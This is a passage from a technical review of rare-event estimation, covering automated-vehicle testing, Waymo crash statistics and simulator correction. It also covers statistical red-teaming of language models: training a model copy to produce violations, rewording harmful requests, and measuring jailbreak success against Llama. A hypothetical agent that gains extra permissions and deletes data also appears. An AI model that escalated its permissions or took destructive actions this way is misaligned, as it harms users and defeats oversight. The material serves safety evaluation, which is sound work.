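Crashes are common in this dataset, occurring in 38.5% of the simulations without the brake, so the results do not show which method would be better when the crash probability is 10⁻⁶. They suggest that simple knowledge about the problem can matter more than the choice of sampling algorithm. The Chalmers team also found that running larger batches in parallel finished sooner but took more simulations, because the sampler updated less often.

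A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* applies a related idea to ordinary driving. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*, the researchers drew about 300,000 short segments, covering 31,000 miles, from a database of 33 million miles of human driving. They sampled safety-critical situations at a different rate from everyday driving and used weights to correct for the difference. From these segments they selected a small set of test cases that represents the whole range, so developers can compare an automated car with human drivers in the same situations.

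Companies first deploy automated cars in areas they consider safe, which biases early road records. A set of test cases sampled from a database guards against this bias, but it cannot include a situation that was never recorded. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles has only a 28% chance of appearing in 33 million miles of driving.

### Why the acceleration factors cannot be ranked

All the driving studies that report an acceleration factor make dangerous behaviour by other vehicles more likely and reweight the results. The factors differ by several orders of magnitude mainly because they measure different things:

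| Study | What the factor compares | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Road miles, including uneventful driving, with simulated miles | 2,000–20,000 |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, against plain Monte Carlo | Dangerous events per rollout | 2–20 |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, against road testing | Time on the road with time on P processors | 10–300P |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Simulated tests of equal length | 500 and 6,000 |
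| Feng and colleagues, 2023, simulation | Simulated tests of equal length | 940–2,370 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023, track | Track tests in simplified traffic | about 100,000 |

The choice of measure makes a large difference for conflicts in the lane-change study. Importance sampling reduced the number of rollouts by a factor of 16, but the published factor is 2,770. The factor of 16 is within the range that O'Kelly and colleagues report against plain Monte Carlo, while the published factor makes the method appear hundreds of times better.

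Even two factors that count the same thing depend on the car under test. The number of tests plain Monte Carlo needs is proportional to 1/μ, so a safer car raises the factor even if the method is no better. Suppose plain Monte Carlo has to run until 30 crashes occur, while another method always needs 10,000 tests. The second method's factor is then 300 at μ = 10⁻⁵ and 300,000 at μ = 10⁻⁸. In the 2021 study, the safer of the two cars had the larger factor. The hundredfold difference between realistic and simplified traffic on the track indicates that the traffic model has a similar influence.

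Training computation is another source of inconsistency. The lidar experiment by O'Kelly and colleagues used five times as many rollouts to fit the proposal as to compute the estimate, but the comparison leaves out the fitting rollouts. Ignoring most of the training computation is reasonable when a developer tests fifty versions of a car with one trained environment, but not when the developer tests only one version.

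An underestimated crash rate also makes a method look faster. When ordinary testing would take too long, researchers use the estimated crash rate to calculate how many ordinary tests would be needed, as Feng and colleagues did for simulated motorways. If the proposal misses a failure mode that causes half of all crashes, the estimated rate is half the true one and the calculated number of ordinary tests doubles. The number of accelerated tests may also fall, because the missed crashes do not add to the measured variance. The published speedup would then be at least twice what it should be.

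## Experiments on language models treated as policies

A language model is also a policy. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. Each token is an action, and a finished text is a rollout. In the driving tests, the proposal changed the policy's environment but not the policy. Here the randomness comes from sampling tokens, so the proposal has to be a modified version of the model.

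Both versions output the probability of every token, so the tester can compute p and q exactly. The importance weight for a text of L tokens is again a product of L ratios, one per token. The prompt and the text so far are the complete state, and each new token determines the next state. The earlier formula for the ideal step-by-step proposal therefore applies, but it requires the probability that the text will eventually contain a violation. Computing that probability means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of ten tokens.

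### Random answers and varied prompts

Let f(x) be the probability that an answer sampled from the model for prompt x contains a violation. The violation rate in deployment is the average of f(x) over the prompts that users send. An average of 10⁻⁶ could mean that every prompt carries a risk of 10⁻⁶, or that one prompt in a million always produces a violation and the rest never do. In the first case, a user who repeats any prompt a few million times will probably see a violation. In the second, most users could repeat their prompts forever without seeing one.

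Most of the experiments below use one of two methods. Some hold the prompt fixed and estimate f(x), which gives no information about other prompts. Others vary the prompt and always take the model's most probable next token, which misses violations that appear only through random sampling.

### Training a changed copy of the model

Yang and colleagues, at Columbia University, hold the prompt fixed. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, uses a copy of the tested model as the proposal and trains a small set of additional weights in it:

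1. Draw 128 texts from the current copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Compute a surrogate score S for each text, a smooth measure of how strongly the copy favours the violation.
3. Compute a penalty R for each text, which measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. Adjust the additional weights by one gradient step to increase the average of S − λR.
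5. Raise λ if the importance weights in the batch are too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.
6. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw fresh texts from the copy and compute the weighted estimate.

The surrogate S guides the training until violations appear, as a severity score does in the cross-entropy method. If a violation means that a particular word appears, S is the log-probability the copy gives that word, averaged over all steps, whether or not the word appears. The final estimate still uses the yes-or-no test for a violation.

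This separation lets the tester use a surrogate that only roughly matches the violation. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. If the surrogate favoured only the delete command, the copy would waste some samples on attempts without permission, but it would still cover the real violations. A surrogate that left out one way of deleting data would be more harmful, because the copy could use that method less often and the estimate would usually omit it.

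The penalty adds up a Kullback–Leibler divergence over the L tokens of a text y:

$$R(y)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{u}q(u\mid y_{<\ell})\,\log\frac{q(u\mid y_{<\ell})}{p(u\mid y_{<\ell})}$$

where y_{<ℓ} is the text before token ℓ and u runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the reverse divergence, not the forward one that Delecki and colleagues chose. The Columbia team's reason is practical. Texts from the original model almost never contain the violation, and a forward-divergence penalty computed on them failed to stop the copy from concentrating on a few ways of producing it. For the reason given earlier, a batch of 128 texts gives a poor estimate of the χ² divergence. It measures the reverse divergence fairly well, because that depends mainly on texts that the copy writes often.

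The method adjusts λ to bring the effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of texts, toward a target. The target is 0.005 over the whole batch while fewer than 10% of the texts contain the violation, and 0.1 over only the violating texts after that. Fixing λ too low made the copy collapse onto a few texts and gave estimates that were far too low, while fixing it too high left many batches with no violations. Like any check on observed weights, the adjustment cannot detect a neglected failure mode.

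### Reference rates down to one in a billion

The control-system tests could not check estimates near 10⁻⁹ because counting takes too long. Yang and his co-authors avoided this by choosing harmless events whose rates they could compute another way. Most of their events are the appearance of a chosen token v somewhere in the text. For each text from the original model, they add up the probability of v at every step until v appears:

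$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p\big(v\mid y^{(i)}_{<\ell}\big)\,\mathbf 1\{v\text{ has not yet appeared}\}$$

The average is exactly the probability that v appears, because each term is the chance that v appears for the first time at that step. Every text contributes, even if v is never drawn. The rarest event on GPT-2 Small with 50-token texts has a probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹. About a million texts estimated this with a relative error of 0.74%, although the expected number of appearances was only 0.004. Counting appearances would need about 4.6 trillion texts for the same precision.

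The 319 events are split between GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). There are 246 single-token events, and ten that require three chosen tokens, either in a set order or in any order. The other 63 occur when a simple word-counting classifier rates a text as profane with confidence above a given threshold. The prompts were "Once upon a time" for GPT-2 and "Tell me a story" for Gemma, and the texts were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long.

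### Why the error measure is a quantile

Mean squared error can make a useless estimator look good. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while one that is 100 times too high has an error of 9,801. If μ = 10⁻⁸ and the budget is 100,000 texts, plain Monte Carlo has a mean squared relative error of about 1,000, almost all of it from the one experiment in a thousand that records a violation. A program that always reports zero has an error of 1, so it appears a thousand times better. Yang et al. saw a similar effect for an event with probability near 10⁻¹⁰, where their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, but the improvement in mean squared error was the largest in the comparison.

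Mean squared error also depends heavily on rare, enormous estimates that a hundred repetitions would probably miss. The team therefore takes the logarithm of the ratio of estimate to truth and reports a high quantile of its size:

$$E_{0.95}=\text{95th percentile of }\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu}\right|$$

A value of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

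This measure ignores the worst 5% of estimates and penalizes missed failure modes only lightly. An estimator that always misses half of the violations has a log error of only 0.3. The strictest threshold in the team's plots is 0.5, which allows estimates as low as 32% of the true rate. The results therefore show that the method finds the right order of magnitude, but a proposal that misses a major failure mode could score equally well.

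Accuracy within a factor of ten is also an easy standard for plain Monte Carlo to meet. It requires only enough texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, which is about 3/μ.

### When the training pays for itself

The table shows results on GPT-2 Small for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten. The sample counts exclude the 38,400 texts used to train each single-token proposal, but the last column includes training time. The top row is an average over ten events with 50-token texts, and each of the other rows covers a single event with ten-token texts.

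| Event | Probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three tokens in any order | 8.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,200 | 640 | 0.56× |
| Three tokens in order | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,160 | 96 | 0.017× |

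For the single-token events, the average time fell from about 25 days on one graphics processor to 37 minutes. The average speedup for events this rare stayed above 800-fold at all three text lengths and every accuracy threshold in the plots. For the most common event in the table, the method took about 59 times as long as counting. Training on ten-token texts takes as long as generating about 46,000 texts with the original model, so at this accuracy the method can't save time on events more common than about one in 15,000.

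For ten-token texts and events of similar rarity, the method needed 1,445 texts with Gemma-2 and 349 with GPT-2. Events that allowed the tokens in any order were harder to estimate than events that fixed the order, because the copy has to cover six orders instead of one. In five of the 235 single-token comparisons, the method needed at least as many texts as plain Monte Carlo, even without counting the training.

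The team also tested a Markov chain method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and rewrites the rest. They gave it 1.38 times the computing time of one estimate by their own method but did not tune it for each event. It estimated a rate of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ to within 3% and one of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to within about 35%. It found no occurrences of the three events with rates below 2 × 10⁻⁶. Yang and his co-authors warn that such chains can pass the standard convergence check even when they find no occurrences.

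Importance sampling is simpler for single-token events than for most real failures. A tester could multiply the token's probability by the same large factor at every step until the token appears, then return to the original model. As long as the raised probabilities stay small, every violating text has nearly the same importance weight. No equally simple rule exists for a harmful plan that the model can word in thousands of ways.

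### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied real safety failures by sending 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

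The researchers' proposal distribution is a version of the tested model that they altered to give harmful answers more often. To keep the importance weights stable, they can mix the original model's probabilities into the proposal's at every token and switch back to the original model partway through an answer, after which every remaining ratio is 1. They choose these settings by the cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the requests and use the same settings for all requests.

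The method matched plain Monte Carlo estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimated probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. But the Monte Carlo reference for each request came from only 10,000 answers. At a true rate of 10⁻⁴, a sample that size contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison excluded requests with a reference of zero, and the remaining requests with a true rate of 10⁻⁴ would have an average reference of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Agreement at the low end is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

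A second model decides which answers are harmful, and its mistakes matter more as harmful answers become rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true rate is 10⁻⁶, even an estimator with no error of its own will give about 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors and could miss harmful behaviour by a capable, misaligned model.

They also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 with the most harmful rewording. An estimate of 10⁻⁷ or below from about a thousand answers may be that low only because the proposal missed the usual way of producing harm. High estimates are easier to check, and plain sampling from the worst rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner. A rate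 estimated for one exact wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users ask the same question.

### Estimating rates over random inputs

Research on rare outputs across many inputs began with the simpler problem of estimating how often a model would produce a chosen token next. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used models with one, two or four layers and always took the most probable next token. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to get reference rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 calls to the model.

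One of the two importance-sampling methods applies exponential tilting to each input token separately, using gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises the target's score. This method misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. The other method therefore takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score.

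Both methods have to find an input that triggers the target, but a different approach, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, does not. It records the activations, the model's internal numbers just before the output layer, and divides each set into two parts. It then combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,000 inputs give more than four billion combinations. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation overall, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is likely to return zero when the triggering inputs are too hard to find.

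*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive splitting to the same activations. The severity score is the target's score minus the highest score of any other token, so a violation occurs when it reaches zero. Gradients keep the samples close to typical activations. The method requires an explicit distribution over activations, and it fits a heavy-tailed one that treats the coordinates as independent. The estimated rate is therefore the rate under the fitted distribution, and some sampled activations may not correspond to any text. A poor fit in the tails caused the largest underestimates, which were most visible with the hexadecimal inputs.

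The paper also shows that the ranking of methods depends on the cost of each kind of error. For a true rate μ and an estimate μ̂, its loss is proportional to

$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu}\frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same loss. With α = 2 and negligible ε, the function becomes the loss that Wu and Hilton used, which is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. Splitting did best at α = 1.5 on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. At α = 2, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. The references are also noisy at the rarest rates, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four occurrences of a 10⁻⁹ event.

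### Jailbreak rates in a population of users

A developer may want the rate across all users, only a few of whom try to defeat the safety training. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume that a fraction η of users are attackers and that the others contribute almost no violations. An attacking model made up to 20 attempts at each goal against Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model rated the answers. About 5% to 25% of attacks succeeded, so η = 10⁻³ gives an overall rate between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

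Their method is subset simulation with a learned severity score, which they compute from the judge model's internal activations. High scores mark a surrogate event A that resembles a successful attack T, and labelled data supply the correction:

$$P(T)=P(A)\times\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(A\mid T)}$$

The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by 27.9%. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.93% after refitting it.

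The correction makes this a weaker test than it seems. In a labelled sample, the fraction on the right equals the number of successful attacks divided by the number of surrogate events. If the simulation estimates P(A) correctly, the corrected estimate equals the attack rate in the labelled sample, which the tester could have counted. The overall rate is small only because η, the assumed share of attackers, is small. The success rate among attackers is easy to measure directly, and if the true share of attackers is ten times the assumed one, the estimated overall rate is ten times too low.

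Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate exceeds the true value by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ, whatever level the simulation stops at. This limits overestimates, but a safety case mainly needs protection against underestimates.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a large deployment will be, without using a proposal distribution. They use the straight-line extrapolation that Schwarzer and Niekum later adopted, fitting the line to the ten highest values of f(x) in a small set of prompts. In their model, −log f for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If it is 10 for 100 prompts and 8 for 1,000, it should be 6.4 for 10,000 and 5.12 for 100,000, so the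 highest f rises from 0.00005 to 0.0003, 0.0017 and 0.006.

The tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Repeated sampling took too much computation for most of them, so f was usually the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those last two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

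Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so the earlier problem of rare traps applies here too.

Importance sampling can give better estimates of f for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

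### From short texts to agents with tools

An agent that works for hours with tools may write tens of thousands of tokens. As the earlier long-horizon calculation showed, even small mismatches per step can make the importance weight unusable at that length. Iterative Unalignment remained efficient from 10 to 50 tokens, but that range is too short to predict how it would perform at 10,000. A proposal for an agent would probably have to leave most tokens unchanged and intervene only at critical moments, as Feng and colleagues did with traffic. Hidden reasoning makes the problem worse because its tokens count toward the weight even if the judge scores only the final answer.

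Tools add randomness that the model does not control, such as search results, replies from other people and the state of a file system. If the tester draws these from the same distribution for both versions of the model, their probabilities cancel from the weight, as the simulator's physics did. Angell and colleagues propose this for conversations, using a simulated user who replies to each answer, but they did not test it. The replies would still make the outcome vary, and the simulated user would become part of the nominal distribution, where it can have the same errors as a traffic model. Each run would also need a fresh copy of the agent's environment, so that a file deleted in one run is back in place for the next.

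Some violations by agents are easier to define than harmful text. A tester can check system logs to see whether an agent deleted a database, but has to judge whether it deceived its user. Iterative Unalignment and the method of Angell and colleagues both require access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot apply them to a closed model without the developer's help.

The method that gave reference rates near 10⁻⁹ could also work for an agent when the violation is a single recognisable command. The tester would run the agent normally and add up the probability of that command at every step. This works well only if the risk is spread over many runs. Suppose the command deletes data, and one run in a million reaches a state where the agent issues it with probability 0.5. In all other runs, its probability is 10⁻¹² at each of 1,000 steps. The true rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A test of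 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of never reaching the dangerous state, in which case the estimate would be 10⁻⁹, about 500 times too low.

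## Road records, physical tests and the gap between simulated and real rates

With enough rollouts, every estimator described so far converges to the violation probability of the simulator under its assumed disturbances. The rate in the world is a different number. Let p be the assumed distribution of disturbances and p* the real distribution of those same disturbances. The total error then splits into four parts:

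$$\hat\mu-\mu_{\text{world}}=\underbrace{\hat\mu-\mu_{\text{sim}}(p)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mu_{\text{sim}}(p)-\mu_{\text{sim}}(p^*)}_{\text{disturbance model}}+\underbrace{\mu_{\text{sim}}(p^*)-\mu_{\text{real}}(p^*)}_{\text{simulator}}+\underbrace{\mu_{\text{real}}(p^*)-\mu_{\text{world}}}_{\text{omitted situations}}$$

Here μ_real(p*) is the rate the physical system would have if it met only the kinds of disturbance the simulator represents. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but do not change the other three parts.

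Suppose someone builds the pendulum from the first section and puts it on a bench. Once in 50,000 rollouts, a passer-by knocks the bench hard enough to topple the pendulum, an event the simulation leaves out. The simulated rate is 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ and the real one is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the simulation is 44% too low. Omitted situations tend to make the estimate too low because they are usually ones the designers did not think of, and the policy was not trained on them. The disturbance model and the simulator can err in either direction, and the errors can cancel, so a simulated rate that matches the real one is only weak evidence that the model and simulator are accurate.

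### Small errors in the disturbance model

Rare-event estimates are unusually sensitive to the assumed disturbances. Take a violation that occurs when one normally distributed disturbance exceeds a limit, and suppose its real standard deviation is 10% larger than the tester assumed:

| Limit, in assumed standard deviations | Assumed rate | Real rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 1.5 |
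| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

The average size of the disturbance rises by only 10% in every row. The tail probability rises much more because the normal density falls off as exp(−x²/2σ²). When the limit is k standard deviations away and the error in σ is small, each 1% of error changes the rate by slightly more than k² per cent, which gives 17% at k = 4 and 26% at k = 5.

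A standard deviation σ estimated from n recordings has a relative error of about 1/√(2n). Keeping the resulting error in a four-sigma rate to 10% requires knowing σ to within 0.6%, which takes about 14,000 recorded disturbances. By comparison, importance sampling reduced the sampling error to 10% with 451 rollouts. Even 14,000 recordings would probably include none beyond the limit, where every violation happens, so the shape of the tail there would still be an assumption.

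The estimated violation rate depends heavily on the assumption. If one disturbance in a hundred comes from rougher conditions with three times the standard deviation, the overall standard deviation rises by only 4%, but a four-sigma violation becomes 30 times as likely and a five-sigma one about 1,700 times as likely. Dependence between disturbances can have a similar effect. In the example with 100 pushes and a limit of 40 on their sum, a correlation of about 0.1 between each push and the next raises the standard deviation of the sum by 10%, even if each push on its own has the assumed distribution. Gusts that last longer than one time step would produce such a correlation.

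A tester can at least check how much the estimate depends on the model, usually without new simulations. The weight is p/q, so the tester puts an alternative distribution p′ in the numerator and recomputes the estimate from the rollouts already run. This works best for modest changes. In the 100-push example, reweighting the rollouts from the shift of 0.4 to pushes with a 10% larger standard deviation takes about 4,200 rollouts for a 10% error, while plain Monte Carlo under p′ would need around 720,000. Reweighting takes that many because the weight now depends on each push separately, not only on their sum.

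Another option is to bound the rate over every distribution within some distance of the assumed one. A normal disturbance with a 10% larger standard deviation has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0097 from the assumed one. The highest violation rate among all distributions within that divergence is 0.0028, nearly 90 times the assumed four-sigma rate, whereas the 10% error multiplies the rate by only about 4. The worst distribution differs from the assumed one only in ways that make violations more likely, and there is no reason to expect real disturbances to differ that way. A narrower family, such as normal distributions whose standard deviation lies within the limits the recordings support, gives a more useful range of rates but depends on the family being right.

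### How far a fleet has to drive

Driving on real roads needs neither a simulator nor a disturbance model, but it again takes a very large sample to estimate the rate of a rare event. In 2013 people died on American roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. This figure comes from the exact form of the rule of three, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

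Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. To estimate a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. That would take roughly 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to bound the rate, though a real fleet is unlikely to drive that far without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

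### What driverless fleets have recorded since

Google's project became the company Waymo, which publishes both its mileage and its crashes. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. The counts below follow from the published differences and percentages, and the intervals, calculated from the Waymo counts, treat the human benchmark as exact:

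| Severity of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo has therefore driven enough miles to settle the comparison with human drivers for injury crashes, airbag crashes and, less precisely, serious injuries. The benchmarks are also uncertain. The injury benchmark assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and without that correction the reduction would be about 74%. The count of serious crashes relies on police reports, so it leaves out a case until Waymo obtains the report.

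Waymo says that it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. A rough estimate from crash records is that human drivers on the same kinds of road in its cities are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Over that distance, a fleet could be involved in at most one fatal crash for its rate to be significantly lower than the human rate. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have two or more about a third of the time. Measuring such a fleet's rate to within 20% would take about 22 billion miles.

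Those human records come from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Federal rules required operators to report far more minor crashes than people report to the police, so the team read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, answering yes or maybe for 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

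Those 50 million miles give less precise estimates for narrower crash categories. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in two-vehicle crashes, which is clearly rarer than for human drivers (a ratio of 0.09, with an upper limit of 0.37). The ratio for being hit from behind was 0.60, but its interval just includes 1. Three crashes with cyclists gave a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. The later company figures, which cover over five times the mileage, show 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists. The study recorded no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over the study's mileage, and a fleet no safer than them would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

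*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a similar result from insurance claims, a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers.

Some of the reduction in injury rates comes from empty cars rather than better driving. The car was empty in nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that, across all American operators, 28% of driverless crashes above a severity floor involved an injury, against 66% for human drivers, and that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. The airbag figures are a useful cross-check because, as Waymo points out, its airbags fire even when the car is empty.

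Jang compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include operators that publish none. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the raw federal data, Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car but its former rival Cruise never did, so selecting "none" returns almost only Waymo crashes. Counting tow-aways as severe is also misleading, because fleets tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. Only the automated car needed towing in 791 recorded crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party did.

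The mix of crash types could also test a simulator. If one type makes up half of simulated crashes but only a twentieth of real ones, something in the simulator's traffic or dynamics is wrong, even if the total crash rate matches.

### Pooling miles across software versions

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine driving by successive software releases, not a single policy. The company pools the releases, arguing that splitting the miles would leave each part with too little statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for judging the overall effect of the service, but it gives weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

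The fleet's growth helps because recent releases supply a large share of the miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin at the end of 2025. Six months later the total was 262.7 million, an increase of about 15 million miles a month. At the pooled rate, about ten crashes a month involve an injury, so a release that doubled that number would probably be noticeable within weeks. Serious crashes are far too rare to show a change that quickly, since even a release that made them five times as frequent would cause 0.8 a month on average, with a 44% chance of none in a given month.

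If evidence from earlier releases could not be reused, each release would need its own 275 million clean miles. The Bayesian methods described earlier can reuse that evidence, but only with assumptions about the update. The same problem arises when vehicles move to new places. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin, where there were just two crashes.

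Waymo decides whether to release each candidate by evaluating it against acceptance criteria, then uses crash data from the road to check whether that process works. Because the evidence for a new release comes largely from before deployment, the accuracy of the simulators matters even more.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

How closely road data can check a simulated rate depends on how many events were recorded. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with any true rate between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles, a fourteenfold range, so a simulated rate that was three times too low could easily go undetected. With 183 injury crashes, an error of 20% would be detectable. A simulator is therefore easiest to check on events that testers could count without it, and using it for rarer events assumes that it reproduces them equally well.

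For robots, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* uses a method called SureSim that does not have to trust the simulator. The testers draw many situations at random, simulate the policy in all of them, and run a random few on the physical robot as well. In its simplest form the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

where f is the simulated outcome, Y the real one, N the number of additional simulations and n the number of pairs. The second term measures the simulator's average error and removes it. The resulting confidence interval is valid for any finite number of trials and however bad the simulator is, provided that the situations are independent draws from the distribution the testers care about and the scores have known limits. It still inherits any situations missing from that distribution.

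The team tried this on two manipulation policies, one trained from scratch for a single task and one a large pretrained model, and needed 20–25% fewer physical trials. A saving of that size could arise if, for example, a policy fails 20% of the time both in simulation and in reality, and the two outcomes disagree in 12% of situations, equally often in each direction. The real outcome Y then has variance 0.16, and its difference from the simulated outcome, Y − f, has variance 0.12. With unlimited simulation, the testers would need a quarter fewer real trials for the same precision.

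This saving can disappear when violations are rare. Suppose the policy fails once in 10,000 trials both in reality and in simulation, and half of the real failures occur in situations where the simulation also fails. The variance of Y − f is then 10⁻⁴, the same as the variance of Y, so the simulations save nothing. Even after 1,000 pairs in which both the robot and the simulation succeeded, the real failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three.

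*Sim2Val* (2025) applies a similar idea to driving, with the simulated result as a control variate. Its simulator rebuilds scenes from recorded drives, so each real scene has a simulated twin. For the closest distance to another road user at intersections, 138 real scenes with their twins and 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real scenes. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. The share of the variance that remains is about

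$$1-\rho^2\,\frac{k}{n+k}$$

with n paired scenes, k simulated ones and correlation ρ. This gives 0.16 here, a sixfold saving, and unlimited simulation would bring it down to 0.01. But distance is a continuous quantity that every scene supplies. For collisions, the correlation is roughly the share of them that occur in both versions of a scene. If that share is half, even unlimited simulation saves only a quarter of the real driving.

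Neither method compares a simulated rare-event rate with one counted in the world.

### Are the simulated crashes like real ones?

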